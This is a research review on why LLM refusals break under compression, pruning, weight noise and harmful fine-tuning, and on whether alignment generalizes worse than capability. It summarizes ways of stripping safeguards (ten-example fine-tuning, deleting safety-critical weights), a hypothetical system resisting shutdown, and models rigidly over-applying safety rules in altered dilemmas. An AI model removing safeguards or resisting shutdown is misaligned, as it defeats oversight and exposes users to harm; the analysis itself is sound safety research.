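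Studies of the models' internals haven't explained which ones lose refusals. The refusal direction kept a cosine similarity above 0.97 in every 4-bit model Kadadekar examined, where 1 means no change. *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) found similarities above 0.99 after 8-bit and AWQ compression, according to Kaya. Kadadekar also found that neurons associated with safety had 1.39 times as much rounding error as others, but this difference didn't distinguish the models that lost refusals from those that kept them.

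### Pruning

Pruning shrinks a model by deleting the parts that seem least important, unlike the safety experiments, which delete the parts that matter most to refusals. The effect of pruning on safety depends on the method used to choose which parts to delete.

Depth pruning, which removes whole layers, lowered refusals of unsafe requests in every model family tested in *What Breaks and What Comes Back* (2026). Refusal rates fell from between 66% and 97% to between 29% and 51%. The researchers counted refusals with a phrase list, which agreed with a person's labels on 92% of 240 sampled responses. Removing layers also damages ability, so the refusal rates alone don't show whether safety or ability declines first.

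Deleting a moderate number of individual weights can instead make a model refuse more reliably, at least when the weights are chosen to protect refusals. Llama-2-7B-chat, for instance, became slightly more resistant to repeated sampling when Wei and colleagues removed the weights with the lowest safety scores.

Developers usually retrain a pruned model briefly to repair it, and the training data affects how much it refuses. The original Qwen model in *What Breaks and What Comes Back* refused 97% of unsafe requests but also 51% of harmless ones. Retraining that included safety examples reproduced this excessive caution. A version retrained without them refused only 6% of harmless requests but also only 50% of unsafe ones.

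## Does the direction of a change decide what breaks?

The direction of a change to the weights matters at least as much as its size. If a model's n weights are treated as a point in n-dimensional space, the size of a change is how far the point moves, and the direction is how that movement is divided among the weights. Rounding errors and random errors of the same size had different effects on refusals. Training moves the weights toward a particular result, so its effects should differ even more from those of random errors of the same size.

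For a small step of length r, the loss on some behavior changes by about

r · (g · u)

where g is the gradient of that loss and u is a direction of length 1. The change is largest when u points along the gradient, and it is then r · ‖g‖. In a random direction it is typically about r · ‖g‖ / √n. With 8 billion weights, √n is about 89,000, so a random step has to be roughly 89,000 times as long as the most damaging step to have the same effect. The estimate fails for large steps, because the gradient changes along the way. But it shows how a model can withstand a lot of noise and still break after a tiny change that someone chose.

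### Four tests along the same directions

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025), a group mostly at Tsinghua University, came closest to a matched test of safety and ability in *Understanding Pre-training and Fine-tuning from Loss Landscape Perspective*. (They are not the Chen and colleagues who measured maximum activations.) The group moved models' weights in random directions, in the most damaging directions they could find and in the directions that fine-tuning takes. They tested the same changed models on general knowledge (MMLU), grade-school math (GSM8K), programming (HumanEval) and refusal of harmful requests (AdvBench).

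Ability also has a basin in random directions. Chen and colleagues report that pretraining creates a wide basin for basic ability, and that later fine-tuning creates basins for math, programming and safety inside it. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the safety basin was as wide as the general one, while the programming basin was narrower. In Mistral, the safety basin was much narrower than the general one. So as random noise increased, the first two models would lose their programming ability before their refusals, and Mistral would lose its refusals while its general ability was still intact.

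The Mistral result probably reflects how its developers trained it. In tests by Peng and colleagues, two versions of Mistral-7B also depended heavily on their system prompts. Without a system prompt, the later version's basin score fell from 82.0 to 64.9, while Llama-3-8B, which had no default prompt, scored 81.1.

The basin for programming may be narrow partly because of how programming is tested. One wrong token can make a program fail, whereas a badly worded refusal still counts as a refusal. It is therefore hard to conclude that the weights behind programming are more fragile than those behind refusal, but the narrow basin does show that noise doesn't always destroy safety behavior first.

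The exact width of the safety basin is less certain. The paper describes safety as constant only up to noise with a standard deviation of 0.001, but one of its statistical tests uses 0.01. If typical weights are around 0.02, noise of 0.001 moves a layer by about 5% of its length and noise of 0.01 moves it by about 50%. Peng and colleagues found that models were completely broken when moved by more than half their length, so the 0.001 figure fits their results better. The test at 0.01 can't confirm a safety basin that ends at 0.001.

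Testing random directions also can't rule out rare harmful ones. If a model kept its behavior along all of 100 random directions, one could be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of directions break it. There could still be a vast number of harmful directions, and someone training the model can find them.

### The most damaging directions

When Chen and colleagues moved the weights in the worst direction instead of a random one, all four behaviors collapsed at the smallest step they tried. The basin that protects a model from random noise gave no visible protection in the worst direction. Capabilities were as fragile as safety behavior, at least at the distances tested.

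This result doesn't show the order in which the behaviors fail. If every score has already collapsed at the first measurement, one may have failed after a much shorter step than the others, and finer steps would be needed to tell. The safety score is also ambiguous when all four tests collapse, because gibberish contains no refusals.

How far a model's weights move is a poor guide to the damage unless the direction is also known. Deleting a super weight moves the model along a single coordinate. OLMo-1B collapsed after losing two weights from a matrix whose largest weights are about 0.83, so the model moved a distance of at most about 1.2. Noise that changed each of a billion weights by only 0.001 would move a model much farther, by about 32.

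The published version of the paper, *Unveiling the Basin-like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2026), includes a proof that the size of a basin limits the damage from any fine-tuning, even fine-tuning meant to do harm. A standard result about averages over random noise shows what a limit like this can promise. Let s(δ) be a model's average score, between 0 and 1, after someone moves its weights by δ and then adds noise of standard deviation σ to every weight. Then

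s(δ) ≥ Φ( Φ⁻¹(s(0)) − ‖δ‖ / σ )

where Φ is the same bell-curve function as in the formula for rounding errors, and Φ⁻¹ reverses it. If the score under noise alone is 0.99, a move of length σ leaves at least 0.91, but a move of length 3σ guarantees only 0.25.

With σ at 0.001, the bound guarantees almost nothing once the weight change reaches a length of 0.003. Changing each of 8 billion weights by one ten-millionth already gives a length of about 0.009, yet the same model tolerates noise with a length of about 89. The bound also applies to the average over noisy copies of the model, which isn't quite the model people use. A wider basin gives a better guarantee, but this kind of guarantee would have to improve enormously to cover ordinary fine-tuning.

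### What harmful training breaks

Only fine-tuning damaged safety alone. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned models on harmful data, the models stopped refusing harmful requests but kept their knowledge and their math and programming skills. This is the clearest evidence in the paper that safety can be removed without removing ability.

The abstract of the published version describes such training as moving "along the nearly worst-case directions" and rapidly degrading a model's capabilities. This is easy to misread because the paper counts safety as a capability. The worst directions for the model as a whole destroyed all four behaviors, so a direction that destroys only refusals must be different. It can be close to the worst direction for safety and still be fairly harmless to everything else.

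Researchers already knew that a little training can undo refusals. Peng and colleagues trace the finding to Qi and colleagues, who in 2023 undermined the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7B-chat by fine-tuning them on ten harmful examples. Peng and colleagues also cite Zhan and colleagues, who removed GPT-4's protections through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, using 340 examples, with a 95% success rate. Those models are old, and neither team tried to remove a skill with the same kind of training.

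Peng and colleagues repeated the training on two models and gave them 520 harmful requests. The table shows the percentage of requests that each model did not refuse, as scored with a phrase list.

| Model | Before training | After 10 harmful examples | After 50 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 0.2 | 85.2 | 90.2 | 95.4 |
| Vicuna-7B | 2.5 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 96.7 |

They argue that the basin score, which is measured along random directions, predicts how risky it is to fine-tune a model. Llama 2 scored 85.3 and Vicuna 73.3, and Llama 2 did remain slightly safer after each amount of training. But its rate of harmful answers was only 1.3 to 4.0 points lower than Vicuna's, and it had already been 2.3 points lower before training. The rate rose by almost the same amount in both models, and after 100 examples it had risen more in Llama 2. This is weak evidence that resistance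 to noise carries over to training, because it comes from only two models and both lost nearly all their refusals.

There is a geometric reason to doubt that it would. Peng and colleagues note that two random directions in a space of n dimensions have a typical cosine similarity of

√( 2 / (πn) )

In a model with 7 billion weights, the cosine of the angle between two random directions is typically about 0.00001, so they are almost exactly perpendicular. The path that training takes lies in a very small part of the space, so a random direction almost never points along it. Because random directions could not show this path, the researchers plotted the line from the original model to the fine-tuned one instead.

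Llama 2 also keeps refusing after small changes in a direction that eventually removes its safety training. Peng and colleagues moved Llama-2-7B-chat in a straight line back toward the base model from which Meta had trained it. With the chat model's usual prompt format, its refusals stayed the same near the start of the line. The scoring overstated the base model's refusals at the far end, because the model repeated parts of the system prompt that matched the list of phrases counted as refusals.

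The amount of training doesn't explain the damage either. When Peng and colleagues mixed the 100 harmful examples with 100 safe ones, Vicuna kept its refusals, as Llama 2 did, and its attack success rate was 1.3%. The models trained on twice as many examples for ten passes instead of five, so they processed about four times as many examples as in the purely harmful training. This longer training did far less harm because the safe examples changed the direction in which it moved the weights. The paper doesn't report how far the weights moved in either case, so the mixture could also have moved them less.

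### Generated answers and likelihood scores

Whether ability appears to have a basin depends on the scoring method. Chen and colleagues found basins when they scored answers the models wrote, but not when they scored the likelihoods the models assigned to given answers.

Damage from noise appears in a model's likelihoods before it appears in its generated answers. Suppose a model that always picks the most probable token gives the right one a probability of 0.9. If noise lowers this to 0.6, the model still writes the right token, but the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability, rises from 0.11 to 0.51. With more noise, another token becomes more probable than the right one, and the written answer goes from right to wrong in one step.

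Both scores are valid. Users see the generated answers, so a flat region in that score is real robustness. But scoring one behavior by its generated answers and another by its likelihoods would make the first look like a basin and the second like a slope, even if the noise weakened both at the same rate.

This could explain why Peng and colleagues concluded that the basin is unique to safety. They measured refusals in text that Llama-2-7B-chat generated by always choosing the most probable token. They measured ability with MMLU questions, each preceded by five worked examples, and those scores changed gradually. MMLU software often compares the likelihoods of the four answer letters, but they don't report which scoring method they used. If the model wrote out its answers, scoring can't be the whole explanation.

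One of their own measurements fits the explanation poorly. Their perplexity, a likelihood score, stayed low until the weights had moved by about 40% of their length. If likelihoods always reveal damage early, it should have risen steadily. But perplexity can reach enormous values in a broken model, and on a plot scaled to fit them, a rise of a few points near the center would be almost invisible.

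The two studies also tested different models and added noise differently. Only Peng and colleagues scaled the noise to the length of each layer, so in Chen and colleagues' study, layers with small weights received more noise relative to their size. Someone could separate these explanations by moving Llama-2-7B-chat along one set of directions and scoring the same MMLU questions both ways. Until then, the scoring explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. The broader claim is weaker, because Chen and colleagues found basins for ability in several models when they judged it by what the model writes, which is how people usually test refusals.

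### Training a model to lose a skill

Harmful fine-tuning targets refusals, so if it works, we should expect it to remove refusals and leave arithmetic intact. That result doesn't show that refusals are easier to remove than arithmetic. To test that, we still need a comparison with training that targets arithmetic and tries to preserve everything else.

Machine unlearning is this kind of training, meant to make a model lose particular knowledge or a particular skill. The closest experiment described so far is *SCALPEL*, which reduced Llama-3.2-1B's translation accuracy by less than a third. Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples had a much larger effect on Llama 2's refusals. But the two experiments used different models, training and scoring, and *SCALPEL* explicitly protected the model's performance on ordinary text, which harmful fine-tuning doesn't do.

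A matched experiment would train two copies of one model, one on compliant answers to harmful requests and the other on wrong answers to arithmetic problems. It would use the same number of examples for each copy, move their weights by the same distance, and run all the tests on both. If ten wrong answers ruined arithmetic as thoroughly as ten harmful answers ruin refusals, the speed of the loss would be a general effect of fine-tuning. If arithmetic took much more training to ruin, that would be good evidence that refusal is more fragile.

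Even then, a model that gives wrong answers may still be able to calculate. It may have learned only to answer wrongly. Similarly, the models Zhao and colleagues studied could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones after training taught them to accept both. Briefly retraining the arithmetic model on a few correct answers could test whether it can still calculate. If its arithmetic recovers at once, even on kinds of problems the new examples didn't cover, most of the skill must have remained in the weights.

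Refusals need the same check. The mixture of safe and harmful examples doesn't provide it, because the safe examples were there from the start and may have prevented the loss of refusals instead of repairing it. A fairer test would remove refusals completely, then count how many safe examples it takes to restore refusals for kinds of harm that those examples don't cover.

Refusal may be at a disadvantage in this comparison. A model already complies with nearly every other request, so training it to comply with harmful ones only has to extend that habit. A capable model has no habit of getting arithmetic wrong, so training would have to create one. Teaching the model to decline arithmetic problems would be a closer match, because it extends the model's existing habit of refusing. Comparing all three kinds of training would show whether refusals are easy to lose because they are safety behavior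 or because the model already has an alternative response ready.

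## Does fragile safety show that alignment lags behind capability?

The claim that alignment lags behind capability is older than the experiments that deleted refusals from models. In *A central AI alignment problem*, Nate Soares (2022) predicted that AI systems will at some point perform well far outside their training conditions, but that their alignment won't extend that far. He calls this a "sharp left turn". The deletion experiments are weak evidence for his prediction because they measure how easily someone can remove refusals from a model, while Soares is concerned with how an unaltered system behaves in situations its training didn't cover.

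### Soares and Millidge

Soares argues from human evolution. Natural selection favored apes that had more surviving descendants, but the apes ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good. When their descendants became intelligent enough to understand reproduction, they didn't adopt it as their goal, and they invented condoms so they could have sex without reproducing. Human abilities carried over to a world of rockets and laboratories, but human desires no longer matched reproductive success as they had before.

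He expects the same of AI because good reasoning is "something like an attractor well", a state that many kinds of training lead to. The same methods of thinking work in every field, much as arithmetic works for anything one can count. But this reasoning can serve any goal, and nothing comparable pulls the goal toward what people want. Greater ability can also undo earlier safety training. For instance, a system trained to accept being shut down may realize that it can't achieve its goals once it is off.

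*"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, a later review of the debate, attributes the asymmetry to a difference in feedback. Experiments and consistency checks expose false beliefs and failed plans, but no equivalent test exposes a bad goal. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* adds that neural networks tend to learn simple solutions, which helps capable behavior carry over to new situations more than it helps aligned behavior.

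Beren Millidge (2024), in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*, takes the opposite view, mainly because judging an outcome is easier than bringing it about. Checking a proof usually takes less work than finding one, and young children know what they want long before they can get it. The reward model that scores a language model's answers is often a small addition to a much larger network. A judge can also handle uncertainty by assuming that a doubtful outcome is bad, whereas a system trying to achieve something has to explore. People also write so much about their values that a model should learn them from ordinary text with little extra effort.

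Millidge acknowledges that a model trained hard against a reward model may find and exploit flaws in it, and he doesn't claim to fully understand how training instills values.

Millidge and Soares are partly arguing about different things. Millidge mostly defends the claim that AI systems will understand human values and judge situations by them. Soares could accept this and still doubt that the understanding will control what a system does. He wrote in advance that good answers to moral questions would be weak evidence either way. According to the review, they still disagree about whether an AI's motivation would survive changes that the AI itself brings about by inventing technologies and options that nobody considered during training. A person who has no idea how to create a plague can still be against creating one, so preferences can extend well beyond ability, but that only helps if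 the preference is still there when the person gains the ability.

None of these arguments depends on how many weights a behavior needs.

### From few weights to new situations

Getting from the deletion experiments to Soares's conclusion takes an argument like this:

1. Safety depends on few weights.
2. Capability does not.
3. A behavior that depends on few weights is shallowly learned.
4. A shallowly learned behavior fails in new conditions.

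Even if all four premises were true, they would show only that safety fails in new conditions, not that capability survives in them. A behavior can depend on many weights and still be shallow. For example, memorized answers to a million exam questions would take up many weights but wouldn't help with a new one. Wei and colleagues make only the weaker suggestion that the small share of safety-critical weights may help explain why fine-tuning removes refusals so easily.

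It is roughly true that refusal depends on few weights, if we count only those that ordinary answers can do without. Deleting up to 3% of Llama 2's weights stopped most refusals, and silencing a much smaller share of the neurons weakened refusal in several newer models. But refusal also needs much of the rest of the model. Refusal is also a narrow part of safety. The deletion experiments didn't test accepting shutdown or avoiding side effects, which are Soares's own examples.

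Capability can depend on few weights too. Llama-7B stopped writing meaningful text after losing one.

Someone defending the argument could fairly reply that a model's skills aren't stored in one weight, since models that collapse without their massive activations work normally once those activations are set to average values. The same reply applies to safety, since the models that Zhao and colleagues studied could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones after being trained to accept both. Deleting refusals therefore shows little about how well a model learned to recognize harm, unless losing a behavior means losing what the model learned. In that case, capability is at least as fragile as safety in the models with super weights.

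Super weights also show that a behavior can depend on few weights without being shallowly learned. Llama-7B's command of English depends on a single weight, yet it isn't shallow in any ordinary sense, because the model can continue sentences it has never seen on almost any subject. How concentrated a behavior is depends partly on the training recipe. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko made refusals much harder to delete by fine-tuning on a small set of examples, which spread refusal across more neurons. The fine-tuning may also have improved the models' grasp of harm, but the spread alone is not evidence of that.

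The last premise is ambiguous because people use "shallow" in two ways. Soares uses it for alignment that fails to generalize, so a shallow behavior in that sense fails in new conditions by definition. Chen and colleagues, who compared basins for safety and ability, use it for alignment that fine-tuning or a jailbreak can easily break. Deletion experiments can show that refusals are easy to break, but showing that they also generalize poorly takes separate evidence. Llama-7B's ability to write, for example, is extremely easy to break, but it works on new text as long as the super weight is intact.

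### Losing safety and keeping the skills

A better argument for a lag is that safety can disappear while everything else keeps working. A model that loses its refusals but keeps its skills is dangerous because it can now help with fraud or worse, while a model that loses its skills writes nonsense and can't help anyone. This argument is based on separability instead of the number of weights, so it may not matter that capability also depends on a few weights.

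This argument is right about the danger, and it explains why deleting refusals is a security problem while deleting a super weight mostly isn't. It is much weaker, though, as evidence about how well a model learned to be safe. A car runs without its seat belts, but that doesn't mean the seat belts were badly made. Any narrow behavior may be separable from the rest of a model, since researchers have removed most of a model's arithmetic or programming ability and left its other skills largely working.

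Being able to remove refusals separately from capabilities would be evidence that alignment lags behind capability if refusals were easier to remove than equally narrow skills. Experiments on individual weights haven't shown that they are.

Separability could also help with safety. If developers could cut a dangerous skill out of a model before releasing it, someone who later removed the model's refusals would gain less.

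Training can make safety harder to separate from capability. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) tested four models trained to rely less on any single internal feature when refusing requests. Deleting safety neurons weakened safety less in these models than in the original versions, but reduced their accuracy on harmless tasks substantially more. Wei and colleagues had proposed the goal of making safety-critical weights hard to isolate, suggesting that this would make models safer.

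The improvement may be specific to the method used to find the neurons, and a different search might still separate refusal from ability. Even if no search could, that wouldn't show that the models had acquired better values, because a behavior can share weights with everything else in a model and still be wrong in a new situation.

### Sparsity as a measure of brittleness

Wei and colleagues also propose using the sparsity of safety-critical weights to measure how brittle a model's safety is. The measure would complement red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. Red teaming can only cover the attacks that the testers think of, so a measure based on the model's internals is attractive. One way to define it would be

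s = min |D| / n, subject to ASR(D) ≥ a and accuracy(D) ≥ b

Here D is a set of deleted weights, n is the total number of weights, and ASR(D) and accuracy(D) are the attack success rate and accuracy after the deletion. The thresholds a and b set how much safety the model must lose and how much ability it must keep. A small s would mean that safety is easy to remove without losing much ability.

The answer depends heavily on the test used to measure fragility. In Llama-2-7B-chat, deleting far fewer weights was enough to break safety behavior when the requests ended with an optimized suffix than when they didn't, so the same model would get two quite different fragility scores.

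No search can check every set of weights, so any published value of s is an upper limit. Wei and colleagues tried cutoffs from 0.1% to 90% for both safety and general ability. A less thorough search of another model would probably give a higher value and make that model look more robust than it is. Comparing models would require the same scoring method, similar example requests and equal effort in each search.

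*Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the usual scores for ranking weights assume that every weight will change by the same amount or in proportion to its size, although weights vary differently in different layers and parts of a model. The assumption of proportional change is correct for deletion, because a deleted weight changes by exactly its own size, but it is a problem for predicting the effects of fine-tuning, which changes weights by other amounts.

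The measure also needs a baseline from the same model, which a ratio would provide:

relative sparsity = s for refusal / s for a skill of similar breadth

A value well below 1 would suggest that refusal is unusually concentrated. Wei and colleagues say their method works for other behaviors, but they compared only safety and general ability.

A measure of brittleness should also predict failures other than the one used to compute it. The evidence from fine-tuning is discouraging. Freezing Llama 2's safety-critical weights did little to protect its refusals, so fine-tuning can remove refusals without changing the weights the measure is based on.

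The evidence on jailbreaks is more encouraging. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko report that training models to spread refusals across more of the network made them more resistant to a broad range of jailbreak prompts, although the training included no such prompts. The models also became more truthful. This could mean that concentrated refusals are also easier to get around with a prompt. But the models had received extra training in preferring safe answers, which might have had the same effect without spreading refusals more widely. Testing this would require a second set of models with the same extra training and no neurons switched off.

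Their comparison with other defenses favors the second explanation. They say fine-tuning methods designed to resist jailbreaks left safety as sparse as before. If so, a model can become harder to jailbreak without its sparsity changing, which makes measuring sparsity a poor substitute for red teaming. Their results aren't entirely consistent on this point, since one earlier defense protected Llama-3-8B about as well as their own method against two of three kinds of tampering.

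### Tampering with weights and meeting new situations

Deleting a model's refusals requires deliberately altering its weights. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can do this, so developers can't rely on refusals to stop a determined user. The fragility of refusal therefore matters for published models, whatever it implies about learning. But deletion adds little to the existing risk. Wei and colleagues defend publishing their method partly by noting that the base version of Llama 2, which has no safeguards, was already public and that fine-tuning was already a cheap way to remove refusals.

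Outsiders can't delete a model's weights if the developer keeps them private, but they may still be able to change the model through a fine-tuning service. The developer may also weaken refusals by accident when compressing or updating the model.

In a new situation, the weights stay the same and only the input changes. Deletion results are therefore relevant only if weakness to altered weights goes with weakness to unusual inputs. Chen and colleagues offer an argument that it does, based on the matrix W that turns tokens into vectors. Suppose that changing this matrix by δ_W breaks the model on an input x. A change δ_x to the input has the same effect if

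(W + δ_W) · x = W · (x + δ_x), which requires W · δ_x = δ_W · x

Since W can produce any vector of the right length, some δ_x always satisfies this equation. Altering the input by δ_x has the same effect as altering the matrix, so the model breaks in both cases.

The argument is narrower than it seems. The input that solves the equation is usually a mixture of fractions of many tokens, so nobody could type it. The argument also applies only to the first matrix, but the safety-critical weights that researchers deleted were in later layers. Finally, it concerns inputs constructed to break the model. It could help explain jailbreaks, but a model that fails on such inputs can still behave well in unfamiliar situations that nobody designed to break it.

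In *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks*, Choi and Kwon (2026) tested new situations more directly, using 12 models with unaltered weights. They added an update to each of 351 multiple-choice dilemmas about AI safety, making the normally safe choice harmful. For example, leaving a running process alone is usually the cautious choice, but not if the process is encrypting a company's files for ransom. They made similar changes to 200 questions about everyday common sense. The table shows how often models that first answered correctly kept their answer after the update made it wrong.

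| Model | Safety dilemmas | Common sense |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77.6% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.8% | 15.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 38.0% | 22.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.8% | 10.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17.2% | 8.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 16.2% | 15.4% |
| Average of all 12 | 32.4% | 15.1% |

All 12 models did worse on the safety dilemmas than on the common-sense questions. Guessing doesn't explain this, because a model that guessed after the update would keep its old answer 25% of the time on the safety dilemmas and about 27% of the time on the common-sense questions. Flawed questions don't explain much of it, since human reviewers judged 94.3% of a sample of the altered questions valid. But the updates to the safety dilemmas may have been harder to apply. The difference was less than one point in Qwen3-32B, so a large gap isn't inevitable.

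These results give some support to the view that safety generalizes worse than ability, but the models failed because they kept following a safety rule when they should have made an exception. Choi and Kwon examined 121 failed written answers from 11 models. For ten of the models, every failed answer took the update into account. About three quarters of all the failed answers ruled out the necessary action under any circumstances. Evidently, a model can apply a safety rule too rigidly when the situation changes, even if deleting a few weights would easily break that rule.

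Llama-3.1-8B had the highest failure rate of the 12 models in the new situations, even though Chen and colleagues found that its refusals withstood as much random noise in its weights as its general ability did. Limited ability partly explains the failures, since the model took the update into account in only 59% of its failed answers.

Experiments that vary the training instead of the weights have had mixed results. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* trained one version of a model on aligned documents and another on misaligned ones. The two versions behaved differently in tests close to the training material, but the difference shrank in tests less like that material and largely disappeared in realistic conversations and tasks. Separately, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to reward traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction in a model, which then improved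 on 44 evaluations that differed from its training, including tests of deception and of flattering users.

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models given identical alignment training could generalize to different values if they had earlier been trained on different documents about how they were meant to behave. This fits Soares's concern that good behavior in training leaves a system's values undetermined, but it also suggests that developers can influence those values earlier in training. Deleting weights from models like these would show whether the ones that generalize better also have refusals that are harder to remove.
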